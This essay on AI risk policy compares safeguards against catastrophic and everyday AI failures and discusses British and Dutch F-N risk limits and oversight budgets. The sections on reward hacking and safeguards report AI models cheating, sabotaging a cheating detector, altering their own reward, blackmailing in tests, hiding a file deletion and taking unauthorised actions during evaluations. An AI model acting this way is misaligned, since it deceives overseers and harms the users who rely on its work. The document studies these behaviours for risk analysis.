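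*Reward hacking* is a form of cheating in which a model passes an automated check without properly doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. When they later asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misconduct, although the model still cheated. This fits the result with the security course. According to Faisal, Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat went on to more serious misconduct.

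In other experiments, learning to cheat led to fewer other kinds of misconduct, or led to them only rarely. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misconduct on their main test. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on cheats that did minor harm led to much more cheating on tasks where the harm was serious. In an earlier study, Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, but a model in wide use might have millions of such chances.

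The amount of bad training data matters too. Wang and colleagues saw misconduct once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. A company that cuts the mistakes in its training data from 2% to 1% therefore can't count on that to prevent a catastrophe too. The villain-like activity started to rise at 5% bad data, before any misconduct appeared in behavioural tests, so it could be a useful early warning. Training on only about 120 examples of correct code also nearly eliminated the misconduct caused by insecure code.

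Not every kind of text about wrongdoing has this effect, either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause broad misconduct, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

Good behaviour can also spread to new situations, but not from every kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional test in which Anthropic's models could blackmail or sabotage someone to reach a goal. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model behaved well cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did little to improve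 the model's behaviour in separate audits.

Training on conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas gave the same improvement on the test with 1/28 as much data, and also improved the results of a separate audit. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A company that fixes each small failure by training on similar cases may therefore repeat BP's mistake. Its test results would improve while the cause of the failures remained, and the tests would become less useful for finding that cause. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their better methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

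All these experiments test for a consistent tendency to misbehave, but some failures are closer to random. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated consistent from random error using a standard formula in which average squared error equals *bias* squared plus *variance*. Bias is the error that remains when a model's answers are averaged over many runs, and variance is how much the answers differ from run to run. As models spent longer reasoning and acting, variance made up a larger share of their error. In several settings, larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that future AI disasters might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

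Some safeguards work against random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time. If the errors are random, taking the majority answer from five runs cuts the error rate to about 0.9%. If the model gets the same questions wrong every time, five runs are no better than one. Random failures can still be disastrous where one wrong action is enough. Even if a larger share of failures is random, rare systematic ones can still occur. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the July incident, which doesn't look like random error.

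### What Gray Swan's cheating rates can predict

If cheating on small tasks predicts worse misconduct, regulators could use it as an inexpensive indicator. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and never reported it.

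| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

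The rates measure everyday failure fairly directly. If an office's tasks offered as many chances to cheat as the test does, an agent with a rate of 4.1% would cheat about 41 times in 1,000 tasks. But Gray Swan also lists cheating under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks. Cawley (2026) makes the same connection in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The training experiments make the connection plausible, but nobody has shown how well the rates predict severe misconduct.

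Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found much lower rates in its cybersecurity tests, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, *最新安全评估报告*, 2026). Both Claude models in those tests cheated less than the three OpenAI models, but OpenAI's newer models did best in Gray Swan's test. Both results can be right because the models and tasks differed, but neither shows that one company's models will stay more honest than another's.

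A low cheating rate also doesn't imply that a model is safe in other ways. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that two Gemini 4 models resisted it best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. But Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs.

The consequences of cheating can change even when its rate doesn't. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect.

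Researchers could test the prediction by comparing the cheating rates of Gray Swan's 20 models with the rates of severe misconduct in separate simulations. With 20 models, a correlation below about 0.44 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Models from one company tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than 20. Using this year's cheating rates to predict misconduct in next year's models would be a harder and more useful test.

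### How eight safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Against acute catastrophe | Against diffuse errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Measures common error rates | Very rare failures |
| Staged release | Limits early misuse | Exposes fewer people to faults | Slow or very rare harm |
| Live monitoring | Can stop an action in progress | Tracks error rates | Errors that look normal |
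| Incident reporting | Spreads warnings from near misses | Reveals patterns across offices | Failures nobody notices |
| Human review | Can block irreversible actions | Corrects individual decisions | Speed and volume |
| Liability | Rewards precautions up to what a company can pay | Pays victims who can prove harm | Damage that is too large or too hard to trace |
| Variety among models | Limits how many systems fail together | Stops one fault from affecting the same person everywhere | Models that share faults |
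| Recovery capacity | Shortens a disruption | Repairs past errors | Deaths and unknown victims |

*Pre-release testing* gives much better evidence about common errors than about rare ones. If testers run n independent tests and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 clean tests show that a benefits tool fails less than once in 1,000 claims. Showing that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion uses would take 3 billion clean tests, so testers look for warning signs instead, such as a model's ability to help with a weapon.

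Models may also pass a test for the wrong reasons. The US standards agency NIST has warned that they can cheat on evaluations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The program learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training, and taught each one that its grader wanted something different from what its users or developers wanted. Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. A model's good behaviour under a grader may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

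Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning that its models could misbehave as severely as they did in cybersecurity incidents in 2026. Testing can also create an acute risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes agents taking unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Dangerous tests need strong containment, unlike most everyday accuracy tests.

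*Staged release* means giving a model to a small group first and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the first group receives 10 million answers. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 will appear about 10,000 times, and a modest random check will find it. A fault that affects one in a billion has only a 1% chance of appearing, yet it would appear about 12 times a year if the model later gave 12 billion answers a year. A month-long trial will also miss harm that takes years to develop, such as dependence on a chatbot.

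Staged release can do more against deliberate misuse. A developer could give a model that is good at finding software flaws to trusted security teams first, so they can fix their systems before attackers get it. This works only while the developer controls access, and publishing the model's weights ends that control.

*Live monitoring* must meet a different standard for each kind of harm. To prevent a catastrophe, a monitor must recognise a dangerous action before it does damage. To measure everyday errors, it can check a random sample a week later. AISI used a language model to review what agents did in its tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model misses some cheating. Analysts can adjust a count of everyday errors to account for those a monitor misses, but no such adjustment helps after it has missed a catastrophe.

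Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat, 94% cheated when it had been accepted, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents can develop correlated errors just by working together. Removing rejected cheats from shared records might reduce both everyday cheating and the chance of a large group misbehaving at once, though Vaid's results don't establish how well that would work.

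*Incident reporting* catches different failures depending on how much the agency collects. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. Investigators can study a list that short one case at a time. To find diffuse errors, someone has to combine many brief reports. If 50 benefits offices each notice two odd refusals of people with two employers, no office is likely to investigate, but an agency that receives all 100 reports should. Neither approach catches failures that nobody notices, which are also the main gap in incident databases.

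Human review can make decisions worse when the AI is fairly accurate. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The table shows the effect on 10,000 decisions.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 380 |
| 1% | 100 | 218 |

With these figures, review reduces the total only if the tool is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. An office with a more accurate tool could send reviewers only the uncertain cases, or the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

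*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that reviewers can miss errors or add their own, and that a badly designed system can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. It recommends at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one scan report while a developer looks for declining accuracy over thousands of scans and a compliance officer enforces the rules. The radiologist could stop a single serious mistake, but only someone looking at results across many scans is likely to notice that the tool has become slightly worse. Real-time review is most useful against a catastrophe when it covers a few irreversible actions, and only if the agent has to wait for approval.

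*Liability* works best for medium-sized harms, where each victim loses enough to sue and the company has enough money to pay. If only one in twenty victims of small errors gets compensation, a company that causes $600 million in harm pays only $30 million. A court could restore the company's incentive to prevent these errors by multiplying damages by twenty, but that wouldn't help with a catastrophe that bankrupts the company.

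Autonomous agents also make it harder to assign responsibility for failures. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that users set an agent's goal but the agent chooses how to reach it. The law usually holds people responsible for a machine's failure only if they could have foreseen it and didn't take precautions. Developers know more about a model's weaknesses, users know more about how they will use it, and the companies that adapt it for users may be small. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also hold suppliers responsible according to what they knew, controlled and could have prevented. That should help with both kinds of harm, because the company best able to fix a fault would have more reason to do so.

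*Variety among models* changes how failures cluster. In the earlier example, 1,000 clinics used one model that failed everywhere on one day in 100. If they used five independent models, with 200 clinics on each, some clinics would fail on about 5% of days, but the chance of all of them failing on any given day would be 1 in 10 billion. An average of ten clinics a day would still fail. Variety therefore reduces total harm only if a mass failure is worse than the same number of separate failures, for example because patients can go to another clinic that still works. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data, in which case variety protects clinics less than one would expect from the number of suppliers.

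*Recovery capacity* comes closest to helping with both, provided people can undo the harm. A benefits office with enough trained caseworkers can keep paying people when its AI tool fails for a week. They can also reopen old claims if the tool turns out to have been misreading a form. But the office can correct those claims only if it recorded which ones the tool decided and what information the tool used. Caseworkers who never decide claims by hand may also lose the skill, so the office would need to give them regular practice.

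### When safeguards get in each other's way

An alarm that catches nearly everything can find fewer dangers than a less sensitive one. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and ten reviewers can check 960 alerts between them. (All these figures are invented.)

| Alarm setting | Dangerous actions flagged | False alarms | Dangerous actions that reviewers reach |
|---|---|---|---|
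| Sensitive | 9.9 | 10,000 | About 1 |
| Selective | 8 | 100 | 8 |

The reviewers can check fewer than a tenth of the sensitive alarm's alerts. Checking them all would leave about 29 seconds for each, and after thousands of false alarms the reviewers would probably start dismissing real ones too. Hospitals have the same problem with monitors that beep constantly. Lowering the alarm's threshold to catch everyday errors as well as irreversible actions would exhaust the reviewers needed for the irreversible ones. An agency could avoid much of this by using a selective alarm for irreversible actions and a separate random sample for everyday errors.

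Concentrating AI development in a few companies creates another conflict. Suppose each advanced model has a 2% chance of a flaw that lets someone get serious help with a weapon. With five independent models, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is nearly 10%, and an attacker needs only one. A regulator can also inspect one developer more thoroughly than five. But if every hospital and benefits office then relies on that developer's model, one fault can affect them all.

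Kasirzadeh's proposal for central control of the most advanced AI and separate bodies for each sector would only partly resolve this, because everyday tools often run on the same few advanced models. A government could restrict who develops the most dangerous abilities while requiring essential services to keep a fallback that doesn't depend on their main supplier. The fallback could be a simpler model or a team of caseworkers, since neither needs the restricted abilities.

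Liability can discourage incident reporting, since a company that reports a failure may give evidence to people who want to sue it. American aviation has a partial solution. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. An AI regulator could similarly waive fines for near misses and small faults that companies report early, while still letting victims claim compensation.

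Careful testing can also delay repairs. Suppose a developer can correct a model's misreading of a form in one day, but needs three weeks to check that the new version hasn't become dangerous in some other way. If the fault causes 500 wrong refusals a day, the wait causes 10,500 more. The benefits office could send the affected forms to caseworkers during testing. Skipping the tests would be a poor solution, since even a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

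## Formal rules for weighing one large accident against many small ones

Safeguards that work against both kinds of failure ease the choice between them, but an agency still has to decide whether 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Chemical plant regulators have faced this question for decades, and some have given numerical answers.

### How an F-N curve works

An *F-N curve* shows how often accidents of different sizes are likely to happen. N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts usually plot both on scales where each step multiplies by ten, because both vary widely.

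Here are three possible accidents at an imaginary chemical plant:

| Accident | Deaths | Chance each year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |
| Explosion | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Gas cloud | 200 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0002 |

The explosion and the gas cloud both kill ten or more people, so F for ten deaths is the sum of their frequencies, about 1 in 9,900 a year. Only the gas cloud kills 100 or more, so F for 100 deaths is 1 in a million a year. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and object wherever the plant's curve rises above it.

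### The British and Dutch limits

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it and companies had made improvements. The limit therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crowd crushes.

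HSE's limit is a single point, so inspectors needed a line through it to judge accidents of other sizes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document on major chemical sites, assumed a slope of −1. This means an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare.

Dutch officials used a steeper line. The decree *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) required them to compare each site with fixed frequencies for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. The guideline frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, so a tenfold rise in deaths cuts it a hundredfold.

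| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended with a slope of −1 (0.01 ÷ N) | Dutch guideline (0.001 ÷ N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 (the official figure) | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch guideline is 500 times as strict as the official British limit. The imaginary plant's risk is far below the British limit but about ten times the Dutch guideline at both 10 and 100 deaths.

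The two numbers serve different purposes, however. The British one is the most that HSE would tolerate, and a company below it must still take any further reasonably practicable precautions. The Dutch one was a guideline, and officials could approve a site that exceeded it if they explained why. They also used a guideline ten times as lenient for transport routes, according to Staatsblad (2013).

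The Netherlands has since stopped requiring the curve. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note from a national platform of safety specialists, reports that an evaluation found F-N curves didn't match how officials and citizens think about risk. Under Overheid.nl's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), in force since 1 January 2024, officials work mainly with maps of the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that they must still take account of the chance of ten or more deaths. Provincie Zuid-Holland (2023) still assesses calculated risks against the old numerical guideline, and a local rule in Gemeenteblad (2026) also refers to it.

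California's law on frontier AI also uses a threshold of about 50 people, but it sets no frequency limit for accidents of that size. A developer that estimated the yearly chance of such an accident at 1 in 5,000 couldn't tell from the definition whether that was acceptable.

### Harm that passes every limit

How strict an F-N limit is depends on what counts as one activity, since ten sites can each meet the limit while their combined risk exceeds it. HSE counts all of one company's chemical units at one location as a single activity, and it also counts a cross-country pipeline as one. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a model used by 1,000 hospitals is one activity or 1,000, and that decision could change the total permitted risk by a factor of 1,000.

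F-N limits also leave out accidents that kill people one at a time. In the imaginary plant, the small fire causes 90% of the expected deaths, but the Dutch guideline starts at ten deaths, so it doesn't apply to the fire. Both countries cover such accidents with a separate limit on the risk to any one person. HSE's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers.

Many small accidents can stay within both kinds of limit. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a car with a technical fault that kills a very small share of owners each year. The fault causes 0.01 deaths a year if the maker sells 1,000 cars, and 100 if it sells 10 million. Each owner's risk is 1 in 100,000 in both cases, well within HSE's limit for individuals, and no single crash kills 50 people. HSE could still ask for reasonable precautions, but the 100 deaths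 would not breach either limit. Diffuse AI errors stay within the limits in the same way, so a regulator that copied these limits would also need one for the yearly total.

Another approach ignores frequency almost entirely. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes regulators who plan for the "worst credible accident", on the theory that enough protection against it will also be enough for smaller ones. This makes sense for a wall around a chemical tank, because one that can hold the largest spill can also hold a small one. It makes much less sense for AI, because a filter that stops a model from helping with a pathogen won't correct a misread benefits form.

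### What the exponent decides

A regulator can compare accidents of different sizes by multiplying each accident's frequency by N^α, where N is the number of deaths and the regulator chooses α. One death every year and 1,000 deaths in a single accident every 1,000 years both average one death a year, so they score the same if α is 1. If α is 2, the single deaths score 1 × 1² = 1 a year and the large accident scores 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, so the large accident counts as 1,000 times worse. If α is below 1, the single deaths count as worse.

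The Dutch guideline fits an exponent of 2, because under it an accident that kills ten times as many people is equally acceptable only if it is a hundred times less frequent. The choice of exponent depends on how much worse we think it is for people to die in one accident than in separate ones, so measurements of chemical plants can't show that 2 is right and 1 is wrong.

This choice matters far more with AI because the harms differ much more in size. In the earlier example, 12 million errors of $50 each and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $600 billion disaster both cost $600 million a year on average, but the disaster is 12 billion times as large as one error.

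| Exponent | 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years, compared with one death every year | $600 billion disaster, compared with the $50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | Equal |
| 1.1 | Twice as bad | 10 times as bad |
| 1.5 | 32 times as bad | 110,000 times as bad |
| 2 | 1,000 times as bad | 12 billion times as bad |

Even an exponent of 1.1 makes the disaster ten times as bad as the errors. Hardly anyone could say whether their view of large accidents corresponds to 1.0 or 1.1, yet the difference would determine where most of the budget goes.

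### The case for counting every death equally

The simplest argument for an exponent of 1, often called risk neutrality, is that someone who dies loses just as much whether or not others die on the same day. A larger exponent can also lead to more deaths. A regulator who squared the death toll would let 999 people die separately every year rather than accept a risk of 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years, even though that risk averages one death a year.

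A large accident can do extra damage, such as bankrupting insurers or overwhelming hospitals, but an analyst can count that damage directly. If a $600 billion disaster would cause another $300 billion in bankruptcies, its total cost is $900 billion, and the analyst doesn't need to square the loss. The heavy-tail argument for putting catastrophes first doesn't depend on an exponent above one either, since rare disasters can account for much of the expected harm even when every death counts equally.

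Surveys also give little support for a large exponent. In a 1995 study, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people about safety on the London Underground. They found that people would pay more to prevent a death there than one on the roads, but found little evidence that people wanted to pay extra because many might die at once.

In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because research had cast doubt on formulas that give large accidents extra weight. But HSE kept some extra caution about large accidents when judging whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A British company can refuse a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

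The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. In 2008 HSE valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million, so a measure with a one-in-ten chance of preventing one was worth £165,000. At a ratio of ten, the company would have to pay up to £1.65 million for it. A capped ratio seems a better way to express caution than an exponent because it is easy to understand and can't exceed ten however large the accident, whereas the extra weight from squaring the death toll grows without limit.

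In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no function of the death toll, whatever its exponent, is a good enough guide for policy, partly because people respond to what an accident reveals about future danger. They wanted analysts to identify the events likely to follow an accident, such as new regulations or plant closures, and to estimate the damage from those too.

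They were right that the death toll leaves out a great deal, but their alternative requires predicting public reactions, which is much harder than counting deaths. It could also give diffuse errors too little weight. If nobody notices that an AI tool is refusing valid claims, there will be no protests or new regulations to add to the estimate, even though the families still lose their money.

### Where the next $10 million should go

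After weighting harms, an agency also has to turn them into budgets. Saeri and colleagues report that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. If one risk has three times the expected harm of another, it gets three times the money.

Economists usually recommend spending each extra dollar where it prevents the most harm, as in the earlier example of moving inspectors. By this rule, the agency should keep moving money until the next $10 million would prevent the same amount of harm in either programme, or until one programme has no money left to move.

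The two rules agree in a special case, though nothing suggests that AI oversight fits it. In this case, each doubling of a programme's budget prevents the same additional share of its original harm, and that share is the same in both programmes. A budget of x then prevents k × H × ln(x), where H is the original harm and k is a constant. The next dollar prevents kH ÷ x, which is equal across the programmes only if each budget is proportional to H.

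In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, the safety consultant den Breejen (2025) describes a similar confusion between totals and changes in Dutch planning. Many municipalities decide whether a new building near a railway needs extra protection by looking at the total risk along that stretch of track. The calculation covers about 52 hectares, while many new projects cover only one or two. A small new building can therefore be required to have expensive protection because of a large existing building 500 metres away, even though the protection hardly changes the total.

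A hypothetical agency has $50 million a year to spend on AI oversight. Before any spending, everyday errors and a rare disaster each carry $600 million in expected harm. Each $10 million spent on everyday errors halves their remaining expected harm, while each $10 million spent on the disaster reduces its remaining expected harm by 30%. The returns diminish because the agency fixes the easiest problems first.

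| Spending on one programme | Everyday harm prevented ($ million) | Expected disaster harm prevented ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 300 | 180 |
| Second | 150 | 126 |
| Third | 75 | 88 |
| Fourth | 38 | 62 |

The agency can also buy one shared safeguard for $10 million, such as a team that investigates both kinds of incident. The safeguard removes a quarter of the remaining harm in each programme.

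Without the shared safeguard, the agency would choose the five largest numbers in the table: 300, 180, 150, 126 and 88. It would spend $20 million on everyday errors and $30 million on the disaster, leaving $356 million in expected harm. With the safeguard, the agency can afford only the four largest, which leaves $444 million, but the investigators then reduce this by a quarter to $333 million. So the safeguard is worth buying, although it is weaker against each problem than the programme designed for that problem.

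The remaining $40 million splits evenly, as it would under the proportional rule, but only because of the numbers in this example. If each $10 million removed just 5% of the disaster risk, all $40 million should go to reducing everyday errors. If each $10 million instead removed 90% of everyday errors, the first $10 million would leave few to remove, and the other $30 million should go to preventing the disaster. The two risks are the same size in all three cases. A programme can warrant less money either because spending on it removes little risk or because the first $10 million removes most of it.

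### When the probability could be wrong by a factor of 100

The calculations so far use a yearly disaster chance of 1 in 1,000. If the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected harm before any spending ranges from $60 million to $6 billion. The table shows the harm that would remain under three plans that all include the shared safeguard. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

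| How the other $40 million is spent | Chance is 1 in 10,000 | Chance is 1 in 1,000 | Chance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on everyday errors | **73** | 478 | 4,528 |
| Half on each | 135 | **333** | 2,318 |
| All on the disaster | 461 | 558 | **1,530** |

The best plan, in bold, depends heavily on the chance of disaster. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the agency should spend nothing on the disaster beyond the shared safeguard, and if it is 1 in 100, the agency should spend nothing extra on everyday errors. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so two sensible agencies could use the same formula and reach opposite budgets.

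The shared safeguard is worth buying at all three probabilities, so an agency can agree on that part of its budget even if it can't agree on the probability.

An agency that considers the three probabilities equally likely can average them, which gives an expected disaster cost of $2.2 billion a year. Its best plan is then to spend $30 million on the disaster and $10 million on everyday errors, leaving $796 million in expected harm. If it dropped the highest estimate, its best plan would be to spend $10 million on the disaster and $30 million on everyday errors.

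### A guaranteed minimum for each kind of harm

An agency can limit the damage from a bad estimate by guaranteeing each programme some money, say $10 million. Suppose it believes the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If it is right, moving $10 million to disaster prevention raises expected harm by $15 million, from $73 million to $88 million. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the guarantee reduces expected harm by about $1.3 billion.

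The same guarantee for everyday errors is less clearly worthwhile. For an agency that believes in the 1 in 100 chance, the guarantee prevents $238 million less in expected harm if the agency is right, and $220 million more if the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Fairness may be the better reason to guarantee this money, because errors are already harming people who have no other way to get help.

A minimum budget can easily last longer than it is needed, because its supporters will defend it after the problem has shrunk. A team that gets $10 million whatever it achieves also has less reason to show results. No formula gives the right size for the minimum, so the strongest lobby may end up choosing it.

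The agency could guarantee people a level of protection instead of guaranteeing a team's budget. HSE does this when it sets a maximum risk for individuals. For AI, the rule might be that no benefits office may refuse more than 2% of valid claims. The team's budget could then fall once every office met the standard. But HSE notes that such rules can lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst-case scenarios and make companies spend far more than the protection is worth.

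### Spending on measurement first

If the best budget depends on one unknown number, it seems sensible to find that number before spending much on anything else. In the example, an agency that knew which of the three probabilities was right could always choose the plan in bold. This would reduce its average expected harm from $796 million to $646 million, so perfect information would be worth about $150 million a year.

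No study could show which of the three estimates is right, because even ten years without a disaster would barely distinguish them. Research into warning signs, such as how easily AI agents escape from tests, might narrow the range, and would be worth a fraction of the $150 million. The everyday error rate is much easier to measure, but measuring it more precisely is worth paying for only if the result could change what the agency does. An agency risks funding the studies it knows how to do while the chance of a disaster, which matters most, stays as uncertain as before.

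Waiting for results can also be very expensive. If the agency spent nothing on safeguards for a year while it studied the problem, the expected harm would be $2.8 billion instead of $796 million. That one-year delay would cost as much as perfect information could save in 13 years. HSE uses the term "paralysis by analysis" for cases where people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision. Measurement is much easier to justify when it runs alongside safeguards that would be worth having whatever the results.

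### Triggers that move money

An agency can also start with a moderate budget and decide in advance what evidence would change it. For example, it might move $10 million to everyday errors if random checks find that more than 3% of refused claims were valid, and $10 million to catastrophes if testers steal a model's weights in more than a fifth of staged break-ins. Writing the rule beforehand makes it harder for officials to explain away bad news or to move money just because a failure made headlines.

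False alarms are one weakness, as with other detectors of rare conditions. Suppose the danger from AI rises in one year out of 20, and a trigger detects 90% of those years but also goes off in 10% of the others. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false. If money moves after every alarm and never moves back, the budget will gradually shift toward the risk with the noisiest indicator.

Triggers can also come too late. A pathogen released with a model's help might be the first sign that the model was dangerous. Even with a warning, regulators can move money much faster than they can retrain staff, and an inspector who has spent years on benefits claims can't learn to test a model's security in a month. Companies may also learn where the threshold is and stay just below it, particularly if they supply the data.

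The agency could partly address some of these problems by training some inspectors for both jobs, using checks that companies can't prepare for, and making every transfer expire after a year unless new evidence supports it. HSE already plans to review its decisions after a suitable interval, to see whether they achieved what it intended and whether better data would have changed them. Since the full effect of a safeguard can take years to appear, HSE suggests checking first whether companies have introduced it.
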